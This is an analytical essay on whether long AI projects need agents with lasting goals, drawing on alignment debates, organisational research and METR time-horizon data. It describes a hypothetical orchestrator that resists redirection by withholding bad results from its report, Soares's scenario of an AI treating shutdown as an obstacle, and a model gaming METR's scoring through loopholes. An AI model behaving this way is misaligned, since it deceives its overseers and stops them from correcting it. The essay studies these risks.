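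Soares means wanting in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. His example is a kitchen blender. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

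His argument has four steps:

1. To complete a long task, a system has to get a large and partly unknown world into a particular state.
2. The world keeps producing surprises that spoil the system's plans.
3. A system that wandered off towards a new target after each surprise would rarely reach the original one.
4. A system that succeeds reliably must therefore keep finding new routes to the same target, which is what it means to want something in the behaviourist sense.

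A long project can't be planned completely at the start. In a comment on an earlier discussion, Soares gave the example of a researcher doing biological experiments. Each result affects which experiment should come next, and a surprising result may force the researcher to rethink the concepts behind the study. A plan that covered every possible result would be impossibly large, and its author would have to interpret countless results that never occurred. Any usable plan must therefore let a person or system think about the actual results as they arrive.

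The argument is convincing within its limits, partly because step four is close to a definition. Soares himself calls the connection almost a tautology. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree, and says a chess program has a little of it because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. But the program responds only to obstacles inside the game, and does nothing to stop someone from overturning the board or switching it off. A drug-design service might likewise keep working after a hundred failed compounds, yet stop at once when a manager cancels the project.

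Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, questioned whether this is the kind of wanting that people worry about. Suppose a system is good at advising which action would best achieve a goal. If it gives equally good advice when someone asks about a different goal, it was never attached to the first one. It has a general ability to work out which actions lead to which results, and the person who writes the prompt decides what to use that ability for.

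Christiano argued that the usual warnings about AI depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. A language model that suggests a way around each obstacle when asked already meets Soares's definition of wanting, but it would not necessarily interfere with its own safety tests. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings of wanting. He thought AI systems were likely to end up wanting reward, but he rejected the idea that skill at long tasks makes the crucial difference.

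Other participants illustrated the point with a developer who wants an AI to achieve something over six months. People could review the AI's work an hour at a time and rate how useful each action seemed for the six-month objective. The AI would then be more likely to learn to take actions that raters approve of than to develop goals about the state of the world in month six. It might also do worse than a system trained on the final result, though nobody knew how much worse, and training on six-month results would be very expensive.

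Defenders of Soares accepted much of this but thought it missed his claim. That claim connected success at long tasks with wanting, and did not address whether the wanting would be hidden or uncontrollable. They thought people should first agree that capable systems will pursue targets, and only then ask whether anyone will be able to see and change the targets. Christiano replied that if Soares meant only this, the claim was already true of language model agents and was little help in judging how dangerous they were.

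Another argument in Soares's favour was that critics should have considered the language model together with its harness. The model may have no goal, but a harness can prompt it repeatedly for the next step towards one, and the two together will then keep steering towards that goal. Developers have a reason to make the combination more persistent, since every obstacle it can overcome by itself saves someone's time. Some participants expected people to turn any good question-answering system into an agent almost immediately, which would make it less important whether goals can arise unprompted.

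People could still control an agent like this by changing its prompt. In the agents of 2023, people wrote the instructions and the harness, and they could read much of the model's reasoning as it worked. Participants on both sides thought this would be less reassuring if most of an agent's persistence came from reinforcement learning, in which a training process rewards a system for its results. A tendency that training has spread across billions of numbers is harder to find and edit than a sentence in a prompt.

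Soares also makes a related claim, for which he says he offers even less argument. He thinks an AI that learns to pursue targets robustly is unlikely to pursue exactly the target its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good food, warmth and admiration, and eventually invented contraception. An AI trained on long projects might similarly pursue a mixture of things that tended to accompany success in training. If people then tried to shut it down, it would treat them as another obstacle to get around.

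Ngo also argues from evolution, noting that the only known example of general intelligence is humans, who are individuals with open-ended goals and who learned by interacting fairly freely with the world. If developers find advanced AI through a similar trial-and-error search, he expects it to resemble us in these ways. One weakness in the comparison is that evolution selected for reproduction, while developers select for what is useful or impressive. Shah preferred to compare AI with earlier technologies, which improved through research and development without becoming agents. Ngo answered that no earlier technology, whether a unified agent or a distributed system, could do everything people do, so he still considered evolution the most relevant comparison. Shah disagreed, but accepted that evolution deserved some weight.

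### Three conclusions

People who say that long projects need lasting goals may have any of three conclusions in mind.

- The whole arrangement steers towards an outcome. The people, services and records involved in a project keep returning to its aim after setbacks, even if no single part holds the aim throughout.
- One component steers. A single AI system holds the aim and directs the others towards it.
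- One component steers and resists redirection. It also tries to keep its aim when people decide to change it.

Suppose that in year six of the drug programme, the firm decides to abandon its chosen protein and try another. If there is no central system, the research committee rewrites the statement of purpose, and every service that starts the next morning works on the new protein. If an orchestrator holds the aim, the committee tells it about the change, and it writes a new plan. An orchestrator that resists redirection might delay the switch, or leave the worst results out of its report so that the committee keeps the old target.

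| Argument | What it supports, if correct | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo on writing his essay | One system must hold the understanding while a task lasts | Whether the understanding survives a hand-off, and whether it brings any lasting aim |
| Ngo on the orchestrator | One component steers, provided that divided orchestrators can't compete | Whether people can change its aim |
| Ngo on the chief executive | The whole arrangement steers without people choosing its direction | Whether the services merge into one component |
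| Shah on integration | One integrated system does the work best | Whether that system has goals beyond its current task |
| The argument from general-purpose models | Many services share one model and its flaws | Whether the shared model has any aim of its own |
| Soares on long tasks | The whole arrangement steers | Which part holds the aim, and whether people can change it |
| Soares on unintended targets | One component steers and resists redirection | Whether training really produces such targets |

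Only Soares's claim about unintended targets leads to the conclusion that a project would contain a component that resists redirection, and he supports this claim less than his others. The other arguments could all be correct and people could still change a project's aim. Ngo predicts systems with unlimited goals, which would have reason to resist, but he bases this on what he expects owners to ask for and developers to build.

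Resisting redirection also wouldn't help a system do the work. A long project's plan has to change as results come in, and sometimes its aim does too, so a firm gains nothing from an orchestrator that keeps working on last year's protein after the firm has chosen another. If systems that resist redirection appear, it will be because training made them persistent in a way that people can't direct precisely, or because someone deliberately built a system to protect its goal.

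## What human organisations show about continuity

Institutions regularly finish projects that no single person works on from start to end, and Drexler relies on this when he argues that bounded AI services could do the same. Some research on how institutions do this explains why dividing a project helps. Other research describes what is lost when one worker hands over to another, and a few studies measure that loss.

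### Two watchmakers

The best-known argument for dividing work is a parable that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon told in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, each make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger piece, and joins ten larger pieces into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the current piece.

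Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that the phone interrupts either man while he is adding a part. Simon compares them in three steps:

1. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small pieces, ten larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus has to complete one.
2. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average, and costs Hora about five. Tempus therefore loses 20 times as much.
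3. The chance that Tempus adds 1,000 parts without a call is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora's chance of adding ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about nine in ten. Tempus needs roughly 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

Simon multiplies 1/111 by 20 and by 20,000 and concludes that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000, because Simon counts only five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, when most attempts succeed and use all ten. Even so, if adding a part took ten seconds, Hora would finish a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus would need about 268 days of nonstop work.

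An AI episode that ends in the middle of a task loses its working context, much as Tempus loses his partly assembled watch when he is interrupted, so a project made of pieces that survive an interruption should lose less. But Simon assumes that a finished piece stays good. The compounds and animal studies in the drug programme were finished pieces, and a wrong choice of protein in year one would still spoil them. Simon also assumes that Hora knows how the whole watch fits together before he starts.

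Simon's other example, a safe, shows how much dividing a problem depends on feedback about each part. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to about 500. Software engineers get similar feedback from tests that pass or fail, but a company trying a new strategy may not learn whether any part of it is right until every part is in place.

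### Weak connections over a long time

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. He illustrates this with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If all the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, but the rooms take days to even out with one another.

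Heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* at a rate *r*ᵢⱼ for each degree of difference between them. In a square grid of these rates, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large numbers fall in blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and every number outside the blocks is below some small limit, ε. In the short run, each group in such a system, here a room, behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the temperature of the whole building.

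Simon thinks organisations have a similar structure because people usually deal more with others in their own department than with people elsewhere. Departmental boundaries act like the walls between rooms.

Over a long project, even weak connections between groups can become important. Chemists and accountants can ignore each other for an afternoon, but over three years the cost of a compound may decide whether the firm survives to test it. They can still work separately if a short summary gives each group all it needs to know about the other. But some summaries omit necessary details. For example, a report that 98% of the animals tolerated a compound omits what a toxicologist needs to know about the other 2%.

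Simon notes that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though many found in nature are. His theory explains why dividing the work succeeds when a project has this structure, but someone still has to find out whether a particular project has it.

### Where to divide

People can also choose how to divide a project, and the computer scientist David Parnas showed that an obvious choice can be a bad one. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, rotates each one by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the rotations alphabetically.

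The first version has a module for each step, from reading the text to printing the list. In the second, each module hides a design decision from the others. Only the line-storage module, for example, depends on how the computer stores the text, and the other modules call it to get the characters they need. Parnas then listed decisions that programmers might later want to change.

| Decision that changes | What programmers must revise if modules follow the steps | What they must revise if modules hide decisions |
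|---|---|---|
| The input format | Input | Input |
| Holding all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index to the rotations instead of the rotations themselves | Rotation, sorting and output | Rotation |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | Sorting and output | Sorting |

The second version also lets separate groups start work sooner, because they only have to agree on some simple functions rather than on complicated shared tables. It may run more slowly, since the modules constantly call each other, and Parnas thought that avoiding the slowdown would take special tools. The example is small enough that a good programmer could write it in a week or two, and Parnas says his judgement that the second version is easier to understand is subjective.

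The ten-year drug programme described earlier is divided into steps, like Parnas's first version. If the chemists change their minds about what the target protein does, the animal studies, the trial plan and the application may all need revision. Dividing the programme as Parnas recommended might make one service responsible for everything known about the protein and have the others consult it. That service would hold the responsibility for all ten years, though each consultation could be a short episode.

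This approach works only if someone guesses correctly which decisions will change. Parnas himself missed one when he unnecessarily specified the order of the rotated lines, which ruled out some simpler designs. He later called this a design error.

### One design and many builders

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argues that the most important quality of a system is conceptual integrity, meaning that it reflects a single set of ideas. This requires the design to come from one mind or a very small number of minds in agreement. Brooks observes that software usually lacks unity because many people designed separate parts of it, rather than because one chief designer succeeded another.

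Brooks's main evidence is a decision he regretted. The manager of OS/360's architecture had ten good men and wanted ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 men, who would otherwise be idle, and promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150. They also finished three months late, with much poorer specifications, and he estimates that the lack of unity added a year to debugging. That estimate is one manager's recollection of one project, and nobody built OS/360 from the smaller team's specifications for comparison.

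Brooks's solution was to separate a system's architecture from its implementation. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob, and its implementation is the mechanism inside. IBM used one architecture for about nine models of its System/360 computers, though their implementations differed considerably. This separation lets a few architects keep the design coherent while many other people build it.

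Small groups also reduce the amount of talking. If everyone on a project may need to speak to everyone else, *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible lines of communication. In lecture slides on Brooks's ideas, Anderson (2000) calculates that 200 people have 19,900 lines. He finds that if they are divided into twenty teams and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are just 190 lines between teams. The lines inside the teams add 900.

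Brooks's argument supports Ngo's claim that some understanding has to stay in one place, but only for part of a project. Writing a specification is a large task, but it has an end point, so a service could do it. Brooks also wants someone to stay in control of the concepts afterwards, because good ideas that don't fit the design are best left out. That continuing job is harder to bound, since each new proposal requires a judgement about the whole design.

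### Knowledge that documents failed to carry

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' most important product is their own understanding, which he called a theory of the program. Someone who has this theory can explain how the program relates to the activity it supports, say why each part is as it is, and see how best to change it when new demands arise.

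Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group B received full documentation, an annotated copy of the program, written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A.

Group B succeeded, but it needed group A's advice. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, even though the documents discussed those facilities at length. The additions would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. Members of group A saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure.

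Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that a mass of unrelated additions had made it ineffective.

Naur also describes a 200,000-line system for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked with it for years. They relied almost entirely on the annotated program and their own knowledge, and couldn't think of any further document that would help. Programmers at the sites using the system had its documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly ran into problems that the experienced group cleared up easily.

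In "Programming as Theory Building", Peter Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if computers go on running it. New programmers can gain that understanding by working alongside people who have it, but he considers it "strictly impossible" to recover it from documents alone. He would usually rather let a new team write the program afresh.

The two cases don't establish anything that strong. Naur draws on his own experience and that of people he knew. Ten years of alterations by hurried programmers could also have spoiled the design even if the original team had stayed. His argument for impossibility depends on the idea that people recognise similarities between problems without being able to state rules for doing so, but language models don't work only from stated rules either. In *Holding A Theory*, a programmer writing as codepoetics thinks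 the models lack a program's theory but are remarkably good at following its traces in the code.

The compiler case suggests that good notes alone do not solve the problem. Group B had read about the compiler's facilities in the notes but did not see that they applied. The case also shows that institutions outlast their members because experienced people usually overlap with newcomers and correct their early mistakes. A project that ends one AI episode before starting the next has no such overlap unless its developers arrange it.

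### Measured hand-offs

Hospitals offer better measurements, because doctors pass unfinished cases to each other at every change of shift. Starmer, Spector, Srivastava and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied nine paediatric training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada. They introduced a method called I-PASS, in which the outgoing doctor covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, what needs doing and what might go wrong, and the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. Doctors practised this in workshops and simulations, and senior staff watched hand-offs and gave feedback.

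The researchers compared six months before the change with the same six months a year later, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Spoken hand-offs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no control group, so, as The Hospitalist (2015) pointed out, it can't prove that I-PASS caused the improvement. A causal link is more plausible because the doctors who classified the incidents did not know which period each came from, and because the rate of unpreventable harm barely changed. However, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 hand-offs among orthopaedic doctors and found that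 the notes were still better after 18 months, but that readmissions and several complications had not changed significantly.

The I-PASS results are strong evidence for giving hand-offs a fixed structure, which a harness could easily require of AI episodes. They don't show how much worse a hand-off is than no hand-off, because patients changed doctors in both periods. They also don't support relying on documents alone, since the doctors talked to each other as well.

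Software projects provide evidence about work that lasts months or years. In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) studied 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees at Wipro, an Indian software company, and counted how often members of each team had worked together before. Huckman and Staats (2013), in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, report that when familiarity was 50% higher, teams produced 19% fewer defects and deviated 30% less from their budgets. Familiarity predicted performance better than the individual experience of team members or managers did.

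These figures are correlations, and managers may have produced some of the pattern by keeping successful teams together. Huckman and Staats also warn that most research on familiarity covers fairly routine work, and that fresh perspectives might matter more in creative work. The figures may therefore apply least to research and strategy, where people most often argue for a unified agent.

Huckman and Staats think familiar teams do better partly because their members know who knows what and when to ask. This kind of continuity belongs to the team and would be hard to put in a project record. In *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, Staats found that familiarity helped more when people had gained it by working in the same place than by working at a distance.

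### Knowledge and goals

Nearly all this evidence concerns continuity of knowledge. Nothing in Naur's account suggests that the later programmers meant to make the compiler worse, and a hospital's aims don't change when a new doctor comes on shift. If AI projects suffer similar losses, developers have a reason to improve the record, lengthen the episodes or let old and new episodes overlap, but not yet a reason to build a system with lasting goals of its own.

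It is hard to tell from human organisations whether such goals would help, because people carry knowledge and goals together. An engineer who stays for ten years remembers why the team rejected a design and probably also wants the project to succeed. When she leaves, the firm loses both, and it would be hard to determine from a study of staff turnover which loss caused the harm.

The cathedral at Reims comes closest to showing continuity of goals. Brooks says that eight generations of builders kept to one general plan, each giving up some of its own ideas, while builders of most other European cathedrals altered the plans they inherited. So a goal can outlive the people who hold it. But Reims was an exception, and each generation still had to decide to keep the plan. Builders who changed the plan also finished cathedrals, so the comparison is more about unity of design than about success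 or failure.

Drexler's analogy also leaves out much of the continuity that organisations get without planning for it. Employees remember things outside their assigned tasks. A nurse may notice that a patient looks worse than last week although the chart is unchanged, and an accountant who once worked on a failed project may recognise the signs in a new one. Simon observes that formal hierarchies exist only on paper and that real organisations have many other connections. An AI service has only what someone wrote down, and it has no career or reputation at stake in the project. People's own interests can also hurt a project, as when the OS/360 specifications were given to 150 programmers partly to keep them busy.

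In other ways, AI may hand over work better than people do. Once an AI episode has built up a good understanding, developers can save its working context and start fifty new episodes from it, whereas an experienced programmer has to teach each newcomer separately. In year six, developers could reopen an episode from year one and question it, if they had kept the model. They could also test a hand-off note on twenty fresh episodes, see where they go wrong, rewrite it and test it on twenty more, which they couldn't do with a single human team because it would remember the first briefing.

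Copying also makes mistakes harder to catch. Group A caught group B's mistakes because its members knew the compiler in a way that group B did not. Fifty copies of one episode share any misreading of the design as well as the flaws of their model, so none of them could catch the others' mistakes in this way.

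## How long a task AI agents can complete, and how reliably

The number of hand-offs a project needs depends partly on how much work an AI system can finish in one run. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measurements of this. For each model, it reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent built on the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon of the leading models rose from about four minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026.

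### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the group updates as it tests new models, explains the procedure, which works roughly like this:

1. Researchers assemble a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite has had 228 tasks since January 2026, and a program can score each result.
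2. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can from the same instructions as the AI. METR averages the successful times, using a geometric mean so that one very slow person counts for less. Where it has no reliable times, it estimates the length.
3. METR puts the model in a harness and runs it on each task about six to eight times. Each run passes or fails.
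4. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. METR normally counts these as failures.
5. A statistician's S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. The exponent *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (*h*/*t*)ᵝ, so doubling the length divides the odds by 2ᵝ. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks, two-thirds of two-hour tasks, a third of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

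A horizon describes how hard a task is, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also restricts what counts as one task. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Ngo described a similar kind of work when he wrote about his essay. One reason to focus on length, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is that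 agents often seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The table's values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 revision, and the value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from METR's March technical note. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The Claude models are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's.

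| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |
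| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR put Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, but Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours.

METR corrected a mistake in its method in March 2026. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty overstated the horizon. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January values in the table predate this correction.

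The figure for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on a few tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

Easy tasks can also distort the result. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve less steep, so it stayed above 50% up to a longer task length.

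More long tasks would help, but METR's suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31, and the other lengths are estimates. By METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so it gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview.

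Cheating made a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even harder to measure. METR (2026) started measuring it in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that cheating here includes breaking a task's rules and exploiting its loopholes. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding those runs removed METR's data on several long tasks, so the resulting estimate of 71 hours had an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. According to R&D World, METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

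### How fast the horizon doubles

METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its January 2026 revision gives several other rates, depending on the starting year and the task suite. The last two columns of the table show what each rate would mean if it continued. A horizon of 2,000 hours corresponds to about a year of one person's work.

| Period and suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to go from 16 to 2,000 hours |
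|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, both suites combined | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.7 years |
| Since 2023, old suite | 165 days | 4.6 times | 3.1 years |
| Since 2023, new suite | 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.5 years |
| Since 2024, old suite | 109 days | 10 times | 2.1 years |
| Since 2024, new suite | 89 days | 17 times | 1.7 years |

Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. The March correction lowered the estimates for the latest models most, so the rates calculated in January are probably somewhat too fast.

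*METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, cites the January revision as evidence that time horizons are doubling about every three and a half months. The post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of companies' computing power. A commenter noticed that the 80% horizon had already returned to roughly its earlier growth rate after o3. Others thought this suggested that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% values. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the same plot.

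The trends also assume that each doubling is a similar increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by re-estimating the horizons of 26 AIs without requiring difficulty to rise steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which inflates growth rates measured from 2023 and probably those measured from 2024.

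### A constant chance of failure

Someone planning a project needs to know how reliable an agent is on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for estimating this, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. The agent would complete 25% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 12.5% of tasks three times as long.

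The model fits the idea that a long task is a series of steps, any one of which can ruin the result. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because setting 2^(−*t*/*h*) equal to 0.8 gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1.25). This prediction can be checked against METR's figures.

The table compares this with four models. METR's values for GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both sets of values use the old suite. The 80% value for Opus 4.6 follows from other figures in METR's March note.

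| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 3 h 6 min | At most 0.19 |

All four ratios are well below 0.32, but they are imperfect measurements. METR (2026) points out that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because both come from a curve with only two adjustable parameters. Better results on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. Errors in the listed task lengths also tend to lower the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, raise the 50% horizon.

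METR tried to adjust Opus 4.6's figures for these errors, using several types of curve, with and without the public tasks. Where it obtained both horizons, the ratio between them was 0.17 to 0.23, which is closer to Ord's prediction but still below it. Agents fail more often at fairly short tasks than a constant chance of failure would imply, and less often at long ones.

The low ratios have two likely explanations. Agents may become less prone to fatal mistakes as they work, perhaps because they learn how the task works. Or the suite may mix tasks that an agent can nearly always do with tasks that it nearly always fails. In that case, an agent that hasn't failed in the first hour is probably on a task it can do, so it is less likely to fail later even though the agent itself hasn't changed. The GPT-5 results, with a third of tasks always passed and a third always failed, give some support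 to the second explanation. If it is right, the low ratios are not evidence that agents become more reliable the longer they run.

### A year's work in one run

The two models give very different chances of success on a long project. Suppose Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, attempts a 2,000-hour project in one unbroken run. The project is 125 times as long as the 50% horizon. On the logistic curve, the two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.84, so the chance of finishing is 1 / (1 + 125^0.84), or about 1.7%. On Ord's model, it is 2⁻¹²⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁸.

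METR also tried a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last. Ord's model is the special case in which the risk of failure stays constant. A Weibull curve through the same two horizons puts the project's chance of success at about four in a billion. Yet the Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well when METR tested their predictions on tasks that weren't used to fit them.

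The logistic estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data, falling from 1.7% to 0.8% with Naam's figure of 4 hours for the 80% horizon. But the main problem is that 2,000 hours is more than 60 times as long as the longest task in the suite, so neither the 1.7% nor Ord's figure is evidence of whether an agent could occasionally do a year's work alone.

### The same work in 250 pieces

Suppose instead that someone divides the project into 250 eight-hour tasks, each with a 64% chance of success according to the logistic curve. Without any checking, the chance that all 250 are right would be 0.64²⁵⁰, or less than 10⁻⁴⁸. Dividing the work does not by itself make it more reliable, but it lets people test each finished piece, and a failed attempt loses only eight hours of work, much as Simon's watchmaker Hora lost only his current assembly when he was interrupted.

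The effect of a checker is easy to calculate under some generous assumptions. The checker accepts all good work and a fraction *f* of bad work. An agent repeats each task until the checker accepts it, and attempts succeed or fail independently. If the checker accepts even one piece of bad work, the project fails.

1. A given attempt is good, and accepted, with probability 0.64.
2. It is bad but accepted with probability 0.36 × *f*.
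3. An accepted piece is therefore good with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36*f*).
4. Raising that to the power of 250 gives the chance that the whole project is sound. The expected number of attempts is 250 / (0.64 + 0.36*f*).

| Bad work that the checker passes | Chance that an accepted piece is good | Chance that the project is sound | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.3% | 0.1% | 380 |
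| 1% | 99.4% | 25% | 388 |
| 0.5% | 99.7% | 50% | 390 |
| 0.1% | 99.94% | 87% | 390 |

The checker's error rate matters most to whether the project succeeds. A checker that catches 95% of bad work would leave about seven bad pieces among the 250. With the best checker in the table, the project is likely to succeed even though the agent fails more than a third of the time. The retries add relatively little work. At human speed, the 390 attempts would take about 3,100 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for the project without retries.

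Smaller pieces wouldn't solve the problem. The logistic curve gives 91% success on one-hour pieces, but the checker has to judge at least 2,000 of them. If it passes 5% of bad work, the project's chance of success falls from 0.1% to about 0.007%. Smaller pieces waste less work on failed attempts, and they would be worthwhile if they were much easier to check.

The least realistic assumption is that attempts are independent. GPT-5's results suggest that the agent will fail some of the 250 tasks every time. If such a task is retried indefinitely, an imperfect checker will eventually accept bad work. With a checker that passes 0.1% of bad work, this would take about 1,000 attempts on average. A well-designed harness would stop long before that and hand the task to a person to change or divide differently.

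Some bad work also comes from exploiting a loophole rather than from an innocent mistake. When GPT-5.6 Sol did this, it produced work that could satisfy a scoring program without doing the task. A checker's record on ordinary errors is weak evidence of how well it catches work of this kind. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours gives some idea of how much can depend on catching it.

Other assumptions are too pessimistic. In practice, later work sometimes reveals an earlier error, and a team can fix it. But the fix may come too late to help much, as with the drug programme's wrong choice of protein.

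### Checking helps either arrangement

A unified agent could also keep the same aim for the whole year, test its work every eight hours and go back to the last good version when a test fails. With the same checker and success rate, it would have the same 87% chance. The calculation therefore supports frequent, accurate checking, but it doesn't favor separate services over a single lasting agent.

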